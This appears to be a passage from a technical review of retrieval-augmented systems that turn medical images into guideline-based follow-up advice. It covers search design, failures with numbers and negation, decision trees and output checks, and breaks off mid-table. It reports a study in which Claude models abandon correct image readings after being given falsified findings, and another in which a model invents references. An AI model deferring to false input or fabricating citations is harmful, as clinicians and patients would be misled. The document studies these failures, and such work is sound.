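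HeteroRAG directly compares two ways of retrieving documents for medical questions about images. In one version, the system searched with embeddings of the image and of the user's question, and merged the two lists of results by reciprocal rank fusion. In the other, a vision-language model wrote text queries from the image and the question. To train this query writer, a larger model first produced many queries and judged which of them had found documents supporting the known answer. The query writer then learned in two stages, first to imitate the successful queries and then to prefer them to the failed ones. The table gives the accuracy of the final answers.

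| How the system searched for documents | Radiology | Eye images | Tissue under the microscope |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Image and question embeddings | 75.7% | 83.9% | 66.8% |
| Written queries, fully trained | 80.4% | 86.0% | 72.9% |
| Written queries, without the imitation stage | 75.7% | 82.2% | 65.9% |

Written queries led to answers that were 2 to 6 points more accurate than those from embeddings, but only with full training. Without the imitation stage they did no better, so a developer who simply prompts a model to write queries may see no benefit. The study didn't score the retrieved documents, and its questions were mostly about what the image showed, not what to do about it. Removing clinical guidelines from the document collection lowered accuracy by only 1 to 3 points. The comparison therefore favours written queries for a search that has to find one specific guideline row,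 but it isn't conclusive.

### Searching in several steps

One search may not be enough. The Fleischner row for a 7 mm nodule gives different advice for low-risk and high-risk patients, so the system may need a second search for the definition of high risk. If the first passage excludes people with cancer and the patient has had cancer, the system has to look for another guideline.

HeteroRAG writes a separate query for each of five collections, including research articles, textbooks and guidelines, and doesn't use the results of one query to improve another. When a model was only prompted to write a query for each collection, the five queries were almost identical in meaning, with an average cosine similarity of 0.95. Training the query writer lowered the average to 0.73.

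Wind, Sopa and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, tested a search that does react to its results. Their system, RaR, answers multiple-choice questions in radiology from text alone:

1. A language model reduces the question to its main clinical terms.
2. A supervising model creates a separate research task for each answer option.
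3. For each task, the system searches the radiology reference site Radiopaedia, first for the option alone and then for the option together with findings from the question.
4. If the results are poor, it simplifies the query or tries synonyms. After four failed attempts, it records that it found too little evidence.
5. It writes a report with the evidence for and against each option, and the model under test reads the report and chooses an answer.

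The researchers tested 25 language models on 104 questions. The single-search comparison used keywords to find Radiopaedia articles, then gave the model the three most similar passages.

| Model | No search | One search | RaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of all 25 | 67% | 69% | 75% |
| Ministral-8B | 47% | 51% | 66% |
| MedGemma-27B | 71% | 75% | 81% |
| Mistral Large | 72% | 74% | 81% |
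| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 79% | 80% |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 80% | 88% |

On a second set of 65 exam questions, average accuracy rose from 81% without a search to 88% with RaR. Small and mid-sized models gained most on the first set. The six largest did not improve significantly as a group, although GPT-5 gained six points. Today's stronger models may gain even less, but a guideline system still needs the search so that the clinician can check the source.

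Better retrieval explains only part of the improvement. A radiologist judged the retrieved material clinically relevant for 48 of the 104 questions, using a standard that allowed no incorrect or off-topic content. On those 48, average accuracy rose from 68% to 81%. The overall figures imply a rise of only about four points on the other 56. GPT-4o-mini ran the searches and wrote the report for every model tested. A small model therefore received an organised comparison of the options as well as the source text, so some of its gain may come from GPT-4o-mini's work.

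The material RaR retrieved also helped the radiologist, who answered 51% of the questions correctly alone and 68% with it. But RaR could use the answer options as a list of things to search for, and a clinician who uploads a scan provides no such list. A guideline system would have to derive its searches from the findings and from the conditions named in the first passages it retrieves.

RaR also raised the average time per question from 54 seconds to 324. That could be acceptable for planning a scan months ahead, but not for an emergency. A system could search once, search again only if the passages leave a condition unresolved, and abstain if the condition is still unresolved after a fixed number of attempts.

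## How retrieval fails

A search ranks passages by their similarity to the query and returns the top few, even if none is right. A wrong passage can be hard to spot because it comes from a genuine guideline and often concerns the same part of the body. Wrong passages can result from errors in the image description, from tables that lost their headings during conversion, or from the way searches compare texts.

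### Numbers

Embeddings preserve numbers poorly. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan et al., 2025) tested embedding models on 1,000 finance questions, such as who owns over 15% of a company. Each question had two possible answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. A model was right if it placed the question closer to the correct answer. Across 13 models and 18 number formats, average accuracy was 54%, when guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was slightly higher, at 56%, for single-digit whole numbers like the one in "7 mm".

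Embedding models mainly learn whether two texts are about the same thing, and changing a number rarely changes the topic. Surrounding words make numbers even harder to distinguish. When Deng and colleagues put neighbouring numbers into the same long sentence about a shareholder, the embeddings were almost identical, whereas the numbers alone were easier to tell apart. *NumColBERT* (Fujimaki and Kato, 2026) describes a similar problem in ColBERT, which adds up the best match for each query token. A number is only one or two of the query tokens, so matching words can outweigh a wrong number.

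Radiology text has the same problem. *QureRadEmbed* (Prabhu, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a general embedding model placed a finding closer to one of similar size than to one of a different size. The model was correct 52% of the time for size and 66% of the time for left versus right.

Suppose two low-risk patients each have a single solid lung nodule, one 5 mm across and the other 7 mm, and both queries return the same passage. The result depends on how the curators divided the Fleischner table.

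| Passage returned for both patients | 5 mm nodule | 7 mm nodule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Under 6 mm: no routine follow-up" | Correct advice | The patient misses the repeat CT at 6–12 months |
| "6–8 mm: repeat CT after 6–12 months" | The patient gets a scan that the guideline doesn't advise as routine | Correct advice |
| The whole row, with all three size bands | Correct if the language model picks the right band | Correct if the language model picks the right band |

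Keyword search doesn't solve the problem of finding the right size band, because the table lists only the limits of each band and doesn't contain "5 mm" or "7 mm". A query for a 6 mm nodule matches "under 6 mm" at least as well as "6–8 mm", although only the second band applies. Even when retrieval returns the wrong band, the clinician sees a citation to the right guideline and table. The screen should therefore show the measured size next to the size band to make a mismatch easy to see.

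Training can help models handle numbers. Fujimaki and Kato searched 153,252 sentences from medical records with queries that included a numerical condition. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on how high it ranked the correct sentences within the first ten results. Keyword search scored 0.08, ColBERT with ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.44, and their version with extra training on numbers scored 0.50. Prabhu and colleagues raised accuracy on new size comparisons to over 99%, but accuracy on an older set fell from 99.8% to 70.7% during the last stage of training, so a developer would have to retest after every round.

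The search can find the whole row, and ordinary software can then check that 7 lies between 6 and 8. This is safer than having the search or a language model compare the numbers. *How Robust Are Large Language Models for Clinical Numeracy?* (2026) found that most models extracted values from clinical text with over 85% accuracy but were much less reliable at comparing them.

### Negation

A search for "no pleural effusion" can return advice on draining an effusion. Keyword search scores a passage on effusions highly because it contains "pleural" and "effusion", and gives "no" almost no weight because the word occurs in so many passages. Embeddings have a similar weakness because a finding and its absence are the same topic. *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns that "No evidence of tumour" and "Evidence of tumour" can get a high similarity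 score.

In *Negation is Not Semantic*, Sahoo, Sasidharan and colleagues (2026) tested systems that look for papers that support or contradict a biomedical claim. Contradictions often contain a negation, such as "no association". The test had 188 claims and 5,183 abstracts. A system scored 1 if the first correct paper always ranked first, 0.5 if it always ranked second, and so on.

| Search method | Supporting papers | Contradicting papers |
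| --- | --- | --- |
| Keywords | 0.927 | 0.109 |
| Embeddings, with 25 negated versions of the claim | 0.988 | 0.023 |
| Embeddings, with a negation filter | 0.786 | 0.766 |
| Keywords, with a negation filter | 0.810 | 0.750 |

When the system looked for contradictions, the filter kept only sentences with a common negation phrase. With it, embeddings and keywords did about equally well, so both could find papers on the right topic but needed the filter to separate agreement from disagreement. The score of 0.023 makes embeddings look weaker than they are, because that version also used a ranking formula that the researchers think suppressed some contradictions. The filter may also work less well on a large collection. When the team searched all of PubMed, which has about 30 million papers, the keyword version scored an F1 of only 8.6% on contradictions, though this was still the second-best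 result in the contest.

Searches that match text with images also often fail. *CXR-Retrieve* (Erez, Kimhi et al., 2026) searched 5,159 chest X-rays with 90 queries such as "atelectasis and no pneumonia" (atelectasis is the collapse of part of a lung). With a model trained to match X-rays to their reports, only 20% of the top five images fitted the whole query. Training on labels for present and absent findings raised this to 42%. Only 2.7% of the first model's top five images showed both findings, so it rarely made the mistake of looking for both. But that figure leaves out images showing only the unwanted finding, which the model may also have retrieved because the query named it.

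A search may mishandle negation even when the text embedding contains it. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) found that adding "not" moves a text embedding in a fairly consistent direction, but that the comparison with images doesn't use this information properly. The phrasing "no X", which is the usual wording in radiology reports, gave the weakest signal of the four tested.

The simplest remedy is to search only for present and uncertain findings, and pass absent ones directly to the model that writes the recommendation. Prabhu and colleagues show that training can also help. For 17 short queries naming a finding, 17.1% of the general model's top ten results stated that the finding was absent, compared with none after training on radiology text.

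Guideline passages also contain negations, so the system has to distinguish "patients with emphysema" from "patients without emphysema". Rerankers are better at this than embedding search. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof et al., 2025) tested models on pairs of documents that differed only in a negation, with one query for each document. A model had to get both queries right, so guessing would score 25%. Most embedding models scored lower than that, because a model that ignores the negation ranks the same document first both times. The best conventional reranker scored 65%, and o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, scored 77% used as a reranker. The texts weren't medical, and newer models may do better.

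### Minor findings that crowd out the main one

A long description can push the guideline for the most important finding down the results. Suppose the accident patient's CT also shows a hiatal hernia, in which part of the stomach bulges up into the chest. In the earlier BM25 example, "nodule" had a weight of 4.6. If only ten of the 10,000 passages contain "hernia", its weight is 6.9. One mention of "hernia" then counts for more than one mention of "nodule" because hernias are rarer in the guidelines. With several such findings, the nodule guideline may not appear in the top five results. A single embedding of the whole description mixes all the topics, so it may lie closest to a general passage about chest scans.

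The clinician then gets correct advice about the hernia and may not notice that advice about the nodule is missing. Writing one query per finding avoids most of this problem if the software also reserves places in the results for each finding. Dropping minor findings from the description is riskier, because the finding that needs follow-up may be a minor one, such as a 7 mm nodule in a patient with broken ribs.

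### The right guideline for the wrong disease

A search can return a passage that closely matches the query even when the diagnosis in the query is wrong. Suppose a chest X-ray shows lung cancer, but the image description identifies it as pneumonia. The query is then about treating pneumonia, and the search returns a current passage on antibiotics. The citation is correct and the recommendation follows the guideline, so the clinician can discover the mistake only from the image or from the patient, who may have no fever or cough.

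The similarity score can't reveal the error because it compares only the query with the passage. The same query gets the same score whether or not the patient has pneumonia. A wrong but definite diagnosis may even score higher than a careful description. "Opacity in the right upper lobe, infection or tumour" doesn't match any one guideline as closely as "pneumonia" does, so a system that rejects low scores could reject the careful description and accept the wrong diagnosis.

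No published study seems to measure how often this happens. Qmed Asia's fine-tuned model mislabelled 82 of its 168 test images, although some of those errors were only in the grade of a disease and would still have led to the right guideline.

A developer could run a second search using only the findings. If the two searches return guidelines for different diseases, the system can ask the clinician to look again. It could also search for the two or three most likely diagnoses and show the results side by side. Neither check works if the model has adjusted its findings to fit the wrong diagnosis, so the clinician still has to confirm the findings.

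### Cases that no stored guideline covers

A blocked vein in the retina causes haemorrhages, and so does diabetic retinopathy. If a hospital has stored only the retinopathy guideline, the system will probably retrieve passages from that guideline when given a photograph of a blocked vein, because they are the closest match available. The clinician sees plausible advice for a related disease, with nothing to indicate that the right guideline is missing.

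Curators can reduce this risk by keeping a list of the conditions the knowledge base covers. The software can then check each diagnosis against the list before searching, and record any that are missing so that curators know which guidelines to add.

Another common safeguard is to refuse to answer when the top similarity score is below a threshold. *Grounded Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Drafting of Radiology Impressions Using Case-Based Similarity Search* (Samanta, 2026) describes a system that finds similar past chest X-rays and drafts a conclusion from their reports. The system refused a photograph that wasn't of a chest, as intended, but it refused no cases in its own test set, where the top score averaged 0.98.

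High scores did not mean that the system had found the right cases. In a separate test, a search by image alone, the method the working system uses, found an X-ray with a matching finding in its top five results only 63% of the time. Chest X-rays resemble one another, and the system used a general image model, which may explain why its scores were so high. The threshold could therefore detect the wrong kind of picture but probably not the wrong disease. A guideline search compares different material, but a threshold is likely to have similar limits there:

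| Case | Likely top score | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holiday photograph uploaded by mistake | Low | The system refuses |
| Blocked retinal vein, with only the retinopathy guideline stored | Fairly high | The system may answer from the wrong guideline |
| Lung cancer described as pneumonia | High | The system answers from the wrong guideline |
| Pneumonia described correctly | High | The system answers from the right guideline |

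No single threshold suits every system. Prabhu and colleagues give the example of a correct match that scores 0.89 and a near miss that scores 0.88, and they train their model to rank results correctly instead of aiming for a universal threshold. A developer who wants a threshold should choose it using queries from the hospital's own cases, including some that the knowledge base doesn't cover, and choose it again whenever the embedding model changes.

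### An expert check of every stage

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed study of these failures in medicine. Two language models, GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, answered 200 questions with and without retrieval. Half the questions were real ones from patients, and half were long case descriptions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts then made 80,502 annotations of the 800 answers.

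The experts first judged the 16 passages that the search ranked highest for each question. A passage was relevant if it at least partly supported a statement that a correct answer had to contain.

| Measure | Patient questions | Exam-style questions | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Relevant passages among the top 16 | 28% | 15% | 22% |
| Questions with no relevant passage in the top 16 | 25% | 37% | 31% |
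| Essential statements that the top 16 supported | 40% | 26% | 33% |

Kim and colleagues attribute the worse results on exam-style questions to the many details in those questions, such as medical history and symptoms. This explanation is consistent with the problem of minor findings crowding out the main one, but the questions also differed in other ways.

The models then chose poorly from the passages the search had found. Only 41% of the retrieved passages that GPT-4o cited were relevant, and it cited 49% of the relevant passages retrieved. For Llama, the figures were 43% and 28%. Llama also took 38% of its references from outside the retrieved passages, and the researchers could not verify 77% of those. Many had invented titles or authors.

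Retrieval did not make the answers more accurate. The share of GPT-4o's answers without factual errors fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it, or 12 fewer answers out of 200. Llama's share fell from 39.5% to 38.5%. Llama's coverage of the essential statements also fell by 5.4 percentage points, while GPT-4o's hardly changed. The experts agreed only moderately on what counted as an error, so the exact size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain.

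Some errors came from irrelevant passages. GPT-4o correctly called a prolactin level of 28 ng/mL normal when it had no passages, but called it abnormal after reading one that gave an upper limit of 25 for a different context. When asked whether poison ivy is contagious, the system retrieved text about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described her in its answer.

The researchers then tested two remedies on five sets of exam questions. One was a filter, trained on the experts' judgements, that removed irrelevant passages. The other had the model draft an answer and used the draft as a new query. Neither remedy alone gave consistent gains. With both remedies and the number of passages that worked best, Llama scored up to 12 percentage points higher than without retrieval. GPT-4o gained 3.4 and 6.6 points on the two hardest sets and did not improve on the other three, where it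 already did well.

The filter needed training, since GPT-4o without any recognised only 32% of the relevant passages. Rewriting the query from a draft answer is also risky in an image system. If the draft contains the wrong diagnosis, the new search will look for more evidence about the wrong disease.

The percentages probably don't carry over directly to a guideline system. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may choose evidence better. The search also covered 23.9 million research articles and 29.9 million Wikipedia passages, as well as textbooks and guidelines. Lewis and colleagues' collection had only 10,195 passages, all from British guidelines. Lin and Du's guideline search put the right page in the top five for 88% of questions, although they had written the questions from the guidelines.

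The 22% figure is especially hard to apply to guideline systems. If only one passage in a guideline collection answers the question, even a perfect search would score only 6% on its top 16 results. The share of questions for which the search returns no relevant passage is a better measure. The finding that irrelevant passages can mislead a model is more likely to carry over, because guidelines also contain thresholds that apply only in certain contexts.

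### Where the errors arise

In *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) sorted the errors of a newer system by cause. Their system stores about 350,000 pages of medical articles as images. It searches them, filters the results with a language model, and gives the best pages to a vision-language model, which can rewrite the query and search again up to twice. It answered 79.4% of 1,273 exam questions correctly, leaving about 262 errors.

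| Cause | Share of errors | Approximate number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The search didn't find a relevant page | 35.9% | 94 |
| The search found a relevant page, but the filter dropped it | 19.7% | 52 |
| The model received a relevant page but misinterpreted it | 29.5% | 77 |
| A rewritten query drifted off the topic | 14.9% | 39 |

About 70% of the errors therefore arose before the model had the right page to read. Over a third came from the filter and the rewritten queries, which resemble the remedies Kim and colleagues recommend. Both can improve a system overall and still cause new errors, so developers should check which relevant passages the filter removes and whether each rewritten query is still about the patient's problem.

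One person assigned the causes, so the shares are approximate. The table leaves out errors in describing a patient's image because the questions were typed. It also probably understates how often the search failed, because it counts only wrong answers. The same model answered 71.4% of the questions correctly without any pages, so it must sometimes have reached the right answer after a failed search.

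## Turning retrieved passages into a recommendation

Once the search has found the right passage, the system must work out what it means for the patient. There are two main designs. In one, a language model reads the image description, the patient details and the passages, then writes advice with citations. In the other, developers turn the guideline into a decision tree, and ordinary software follows its branches using measured values such as a nodule's diameter.

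### Advice from a language model

*Secure On-Premise Deployment of Open-Weights Large Language Models in Radiology* (Nowak, Laß and colleagues, 2026) includes the prompt that radiologists at University Hospital Bonn used to apply the Fleischner rules to their reports. The prompt contains a summary of the guideline, so the system doesn't need to search for it. In a RAG system, the retrieved passages would replace the summary. The model has to list the risk factors in the report and ask for any missing nodule detail, such as size, density or number. It then gives the risk category, the applicable branch of the guideline and the recommendation.

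For the accident patient, the report has all the nodule details, so the model should pick the rule for single solid nodules of 6 to 8 mm and recommend a repeat CT after 6 to 12 months. Whether it should also recommend a scan at 18 to 24 months depends on the patient's risk. If the report doesn't mention any risk factors, the prompt tells the model to assume low risk unless the nodule itself looks suspicious, so the model would only suggest considering the second scan. The guideline recommends that scan for a patient who has smoked for thirty years, but a report on an accident victim may well leave out smoking. The answer must state the assumption, so a careful reader can correct it.

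In a one-week pilot in July 2025, 22 radiologists, most of them still in training, tried ten kinds of task with the open model DeepSeek-R1. They reported no critical errors when it applied guidelines, but three of the 16 who had it draft conclusions from findings reported at least one. The survey includes only errors that users noticed and recalled, so the true number may be higher.

*FZ-VLM* (Dutta, Manokaran and colleagues, 2026) starts from the image, unlike the Bonn work, where radiologists had already read the scans. A vision-language model fills in four fields for a lung nodule: lobe, diameter, margin and density. A small language model then writes follow-up advice from those fields, without any guideline text. Expert reviewers rated the advice 99.3% for accuracy, but this mainly shows that it matched the fields. The diameter was exactly right in 21% of test images and more than 2 mm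 off in 28%.

In one example, the model read a 5 mm ground-glass nodule as 7 mm. The images came from a screening trial, so the Fleischner rules don't apply to them. If the nodule had been incidental, the error would have changed the advice from no routine follow-up to repeat scans over five years.

Accurate wording also didn't guarantee safe advice. Experts reviewed 88 texts, including nodule descriptions and comparisons over time, and 20 failed on safety. Dutta and colleagues say the safety problems were more evident in the follow-up advice, where the timing could be wrong. The system also needs an expert to pick the slice that shows the nodule best. When the researchers used an image three slices away, the average diameter error rose from 2.6 mm to 4.6 mm.

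### Following a decision tree

A program for the Fleischner rules would ask a fixed series of questions. Suppose the accident patient's nodule measures 8 mm by 6 mm.

| Question | Rule | Accident patient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does the guideline apply? | Age 35 or over; no screening, known cancer or weakened immune system | Aged 52; the record or the clinician has to confirm the rest |
| How many nodules? | One or several | One |
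| How dense? | Solid, part solid or ground glass | Solid |
| How large? | Average the two axes and round to the nearest millimetre | 7 mm, in the 6–8 mm band |
| What is the cancer risk? | Low or high | Not recorded |
| What follows? | The matching cell of the table | CT after 6–12 months; the advice on a second scan depends on the risk |

The program can't skip a question or misjudge whether 7 lies between 6 and 8. It also doesn't need to guess the missing risk category. The first scan is the same for both categories, so the program can recommend it now and prompt for smoking status before advising on the second.

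Small programming choices can change the recommendation, however. A nodule that averages 8.4 mm counts as 8 mm and belongs in the middle band. If the program assigns the band before rounding, it puts the patient in the top band, where the options at three months include a biopsy.

Developers also have to define terms that the guideline leaves open, such as how recent a "known cancer" must be. Massachusetts General Hospital uses a separate flowchart for patients who have had cancer within the last five years, with scans at 3, 6, 12 and 24 months unless their treatment plan sets other dates.

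A decision tree uses only the details that its branches check. If the developers left out the exception for benign-looking nodules next to a fissure, the program would recommend a scan even when the image description mentions the fissure. A language model might use that detail to apply the exception. It can also interpret phrases such as "suspicious appearance", whereas a tree needs another component to turn the appearance into a yes or no.

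### INFORM-CT

Tankel, Mazor and colleagues (2026), in *INFORM-CT*, tested the decision-tree design on real scans, starting from the image. They used guidelines from the American College of Radiology for incidental findings in the liver, kidneys and pancreas. The system works in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the guideline PDF, including its figures, tables and footnotes, and converts it into a tree of checks, measurements and recommendations.
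2. Claude 3.5 writes a Python program that follows the tree, using a fixed set of functions. The system runs each draft and returns the results to the model until the program passes checks on its syntax and meaning.
3. The program analyses the scan. Segmentation models outline the organ and any masses in it. Other functions measure each mass's diameter, its brightness on CT and the thickness of its border. MERLIN, a vision-language model for abdominal CT, judges features that are harder to measure, such as whether a mass looks suspicious.
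4. The program follows the tree for each mass and combines the results into one recommendation for the patient.

In the liver program, for example, a mass of 1 cm or less needs no follow-up if the patient is low-risk, but needs an MRI scan within 3 to 6 months if the patient is high-risk. For a mass between 1 and 1.5 cm, the advice also depends on how the mass looks. The program takes the patient's risk from background information, not from the scan.

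The researchers compared the system with MERLIN alone, which picked the tree path whose text best matched the scan and the patient's background. The table shows how often each method reached the correct recommendation.

| Organ | Scans | Random choice | MERLIN alone | INFORM-CT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liver | 168 | 10% | 13% | 63% |
| Kidney | 98 | 17% | 49% | 60% |
| Pancreas | 188 | 7% | 11% | 41% |

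INFORM-CT did much better than MERLIN on the liver and pancreas. The kidney result is less clear, because a gap of 11 points on 98 scans may be partly due to chance. Even for the liver, more than a third of the recommendations were wrong, which is far too many to rely on them without a radiologist's check.

Most of the benefit seems to come from outlining and measuring the masses. When the researchers gave the segmentation tasks to MERLIN instead, accuracy on the liver fell from 63% to 20%. The system was still weak at judging appearance. In one case, it correctly outlined three liver masses of about 2.0, 0.7 and 0.4 cm, but classed them as suspicious and recommended more imaging, although they looked benign. MERLIN compares its labels with the whole scan, which makes it poorly suited to judging one mass among several.

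The pancreas guideline requires more of these judgements. One program splits "high-risk features" into four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the cyst has a solid component, and can raise a flag if any answer is yes. If each question had a 10% false alarm rate and the errors were independent, the program would flag about 34% of patients who had none of the features.

The tree also shows the reasons for each recommendation, which a clinician can check. For the liver, the final recommendation was correct in 106 scans, and the whole path was correct in 92 (55% of all liver scans). In the other 14, the system reached the correct recommendation through a path that contained an error.

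These figures depend on reference answers from a language model, GPT-4o, which read each radiologist's report and chose the path that seemed to match it. If it misread a report, a correct recommendation could be marked wrong. GPT-4o had also built the tree. If it misrepresented part of the guideline in it, the program and the reference answer could contain the same error, and wrong advice would be marked correct. The true accuracy could therefore be higher or lower than reported.

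The choice of scans probably made the task easier. Tankel and colleagues used scans taken at the stage of contrast injection when existing segmentation models detect masses best. They also included scans that doctors had ordered to examine the liver, so not all the findings were incidental. The language models date from 2024, and newer ones may write better programs, but the researchers consider the segmentation and vision models the main limit.

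### Results when people supply the findings

Systems that work only with text often score higher, but they don't have to read an image. Lewis and colleagues tested their NICE guideline system on 70 questions, giving the language model the ten best passages for each. Seven clinicians scored the answers. GPT-4.1 averaged 98.7% for accuracy, and o4-mini, a reasoning model, averaged 96.6%. On average, each clinician judged one answer from GPT-4.1 and three from o4-mini to be unsafe.

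The unsafe answers were mostly incomplete, such as those that left out some of the criteria for cancer screening. Faithfulness scores don't detect omissions. O4-mini scored 99.5% on faithfulness, slightly above GPT-4.1's 99.3%, although it gave more unsafe answers. Lewis and colleagues suggest that non-reasoning models are better suited to health care, but they had clinicians compare only one model of each kind.

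The questions were also simpler than a clinical case. One was which factors put babies at higher risk of significant jaundice, and the answer was a list from a single guideline. An image-based system has to work out which guideline the patient needs and whether its conditions hold.

Kaya, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o for Automated Determination of Follow-up Examinations Based on Radiology Reports*, gave GPT-4o 100 CT and MRI reports from real patients at two German hospitals, mostly on cancer, and asked when the next scan should be and what type. Two radiologists answered the same question. Neither GPT-4o nor the radiologists received guideline text with the reports. Two senior radiologists then compared the answers with the guidelines, without knowing who had written each answer.

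| Result, out of 100 reports | GPT-4o | Radiologist in training | Board-certified radiologist |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Timing exactly right | 57 | 46 | 59 |
| Timing partly right, no likely harm | 39 | 29 | 31 |
| Timing wrong and potentially harmful | 4 | 25 | 10 |
| Suitable type of scan | 90 | 94 | 95 |
| Covered every finding that needed follow-up | 92 | 91 | 80 |

GPT-4o gave fewer potentially harmful dates than either radiologist, though its lead over the board-certified one could be due to chance. But it gave exactly the right timing in only 57 cases. In head and neck imaging, where guidelines differ more, it did so in eight of 25. A guideline passage or decision tree could supply the exact interval, so retrieval might improve these results.

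Each report contained the patient's history, the referring doctor's question and the radiologist's conclusion, which an image description lacks. An image-based system that receives only "one solid nodule, 7 mm" would have to get the history elsewhere, and it couldn't rely on a radiologist to have found the nodule.

*Enhancing pancreatic cancer staging with large language models* (Johno, Johno and colleagues, 2026) tested how well a model applies complicated rules. Radiologists wrote CT findings for 100 fictional patients with pancreatic cancer. The model had to classify each tumour by its size and spread, the structures it had invaded and whether surgeons could remove it. A case counted as correct only if the model got every part right.

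| What Gemini 2.0 Flash received | Cases fully correct |
| --- | --- |
| The findings only | 35% |
| The findings and the guideline's 4,376 words on staging | 38% |
| The findings and retrieved excerpts, through Google's NotebookLM | 70% |

Giving the model all the staging rules hardly helped, while retrieval doubled its accuracy. The researchers credit retrieval for the difference, but NotebookLM may differ in other ways, since Google doesn't publish its settings. Newer models may also make better use of a long text.

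The excerpts contained all the necessary rules in 92 cases, yet 22 of those answers were still wrong. In one, the model treated invasion of the vein from the spleen as invasion of the portal vein, and classed a removable tumour as borderline. It also classed seven of the 42 removable tumours as unremovable, a mistake that could deprive a patient of the chance of surgery. The researchers consider their results upper limits because the fictional findings were complete and unambiguous. An image description may be incomplete and ambiguous.

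The form of a guideline can matter more than access to it. Kaya and colleagues cite a study of pancreatic cysts in which GPT-4o gave correct follow-up advice in 40% to 42% of cases from its own knowledge. Accuracy rose to 90% to 92% when the model was given flowcharts and tables from the guideline, but fell to 24% to 25% with ordinary text retrieval. For guidelines that depend on a flowchart, developers should therefore give the model the flowchart or use a decision tree.

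### Ranking evidence by authority

A search by similarity may rank a background paragraph above the recommendation it explains. *ClinicBot* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) describes a system that avoids this for the American Diabetes Association's 2025 guideline. A language model first picks the section that fits the question. The software then takes that section's formal recommendations, then its tables of criteria, then its explanatory text, regardless of how closely each passage resembles the question.

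The approach works well when a guideline's recommendations contain everything important. It would give the lowest rank to the Fleischner exclusions that appear only in the text, unless curators had attached them to the table rows. Picking the wrong section is also a serious error, because the system then has no access to the right recommendation.

Nananukul and Kejriwal tested ClinicBot on 30 questions about diabetes. It answered 19 fully and correctly, 10 incompletely and one incorrectly. The reported accuracy of 96% counts the incomplete answers as correct. The researchers describe the omissions as minor, such as second-choice medicines, but the NICE study shows that incomplete answers can be unsafe. They didn't compare their ranking by authority with an ordinary search, so its benefit remains unmeasured.

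### Controls on the output

Developers can add checks that run before the clinician sees a recommendation. ClinicBot rejects any claim that doesn't cite a numbered recommendation or table row, so the clinician can check the cited item instead of searching a long document. It also checks that any threshold in the answer exactly matches the retrieved text.

ClinicBot's own example shows a gap in these checks. For a 45-year-old man with a fasting glucose of 130 mg/dL, the system reports to the clinician that this indicates prediabetes, citing the prediabetes range of 100 to 125. The answer passes because the range is copied correctly, even though 130 is above it. A few lines of code could compare the patient's value with the cited range and block the answer if the value falls outside it.

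Required fields prevent the system from giving advice before it has the necessary facts. The Bonn prompt for heart scans makes the model ask whether the patient's chest pain is stable or acute, because the advice differs. The nodule prompt could likewise make the model ask about cancer risk instead of assuming it is low. Having software check the fields is safer than relying on the prompt, since a model may not follow every instruction.

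Quoting the guideline avoids changing its meaning. For a single solid nodule over 8 mm, the Fleischner table recommends considering CT, PET/CT or a tissue sample at three months. The Bonn summary has "CT at 3 months, consider PET/CT or tissue sampling", which turns one of the three options into a firm instruction. Lewis and colleagues describe a chatbot for University College London Hospital that can only quote guidelines word for word. It found all the critical information in a test, but the test covered only six small documents.

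Even an exact quotation can mislead if it loses its layout. In NICE's thyroid guideline, an instruction about an extra hormone test follows a list of patient groups, and its indentation shows that it applies to all of them. The language model that graded the NICE system's answers treated the instruction as applying only to children and young people, so it marked down a correct answer about adults. The screen should therefore show the quotation with its heading and surrounding text, or as an image of the original page. The system still has to explain why the passage fits the patient, and it should keep that explanation separate from the quotation.

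It is easy to tell a model to abstain, but harder to make it do so reliably. The NICE system has a fixed reply for when the passages contain nothing relevant, and ClinicBot refuses when the chosen section has too little evidence. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't thoroughly test whether their system rejects unsuitable questions, and Nananukul and Kejriwal report no results for refusals. When a system refuses, it should also explain why, so that the clinician knows whether to ask the patient about smoking, measure the nodule again or look for a different guideline.

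## How recommendations go wrong

A recommendation can match the guideline passage it came from and still be wrong for the patient if the image description contains an error. Suppose a single solid lung nodule has an average diameter of 9 mm, but the description gives 7 mm. The search returns the right Fleischner row, the language model reads the 6–8 mm band correctly, and the system recommends a repeat CT after 6 to 12 months. For a 9 mm nodule, the guideline advises considering CT, PET/CT or a tissue sample at three months. If the nodule is cancer, the error could delay the diagnosis by three to nine months.

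### Why a citation check passes wrong advice

A citation check compares each claim in an answer with the text that the answer cites. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) evaluates a version in which the answering model quotes its sources word for word and a second language model judges whether each quotation supports the claim. This can catch an invented interval or a citation to the wrong table, but not the error in the nodule's size, because it doesn't compare the answer with the scan. Most other automatic checks don't make that comparison either.

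| Check | What it compares | Result for the 9 mm nodule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citation check | Recommendation and passage | Pass: the passage gives 6–12 months |
| Range check | Described size and size band | Pass: 7 mm lies between 6 and 8 |
| Similarity score | Query and passage | Pass: both concern a single solid nodule |
| Second measurement | Described size and scan | Fail: the nodule measures 9 mm |

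Developers could also give the scan to the model that writes the recommendation, hoping it will notice a mismatch. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) tests whether models keep their own reading of an image. Four Claude models answered 20 yes-or-no questions about radiology images. The researchers then supplied a false finding, either as the output of an image analysis tool or as a sentence from a supposed radiologist, and asked again. The table shows how often a correct answer became wrong.

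| Model | Correct first answers | Changed after false tool output | Changed after false radiologist's statement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18 | 83% | 89% |
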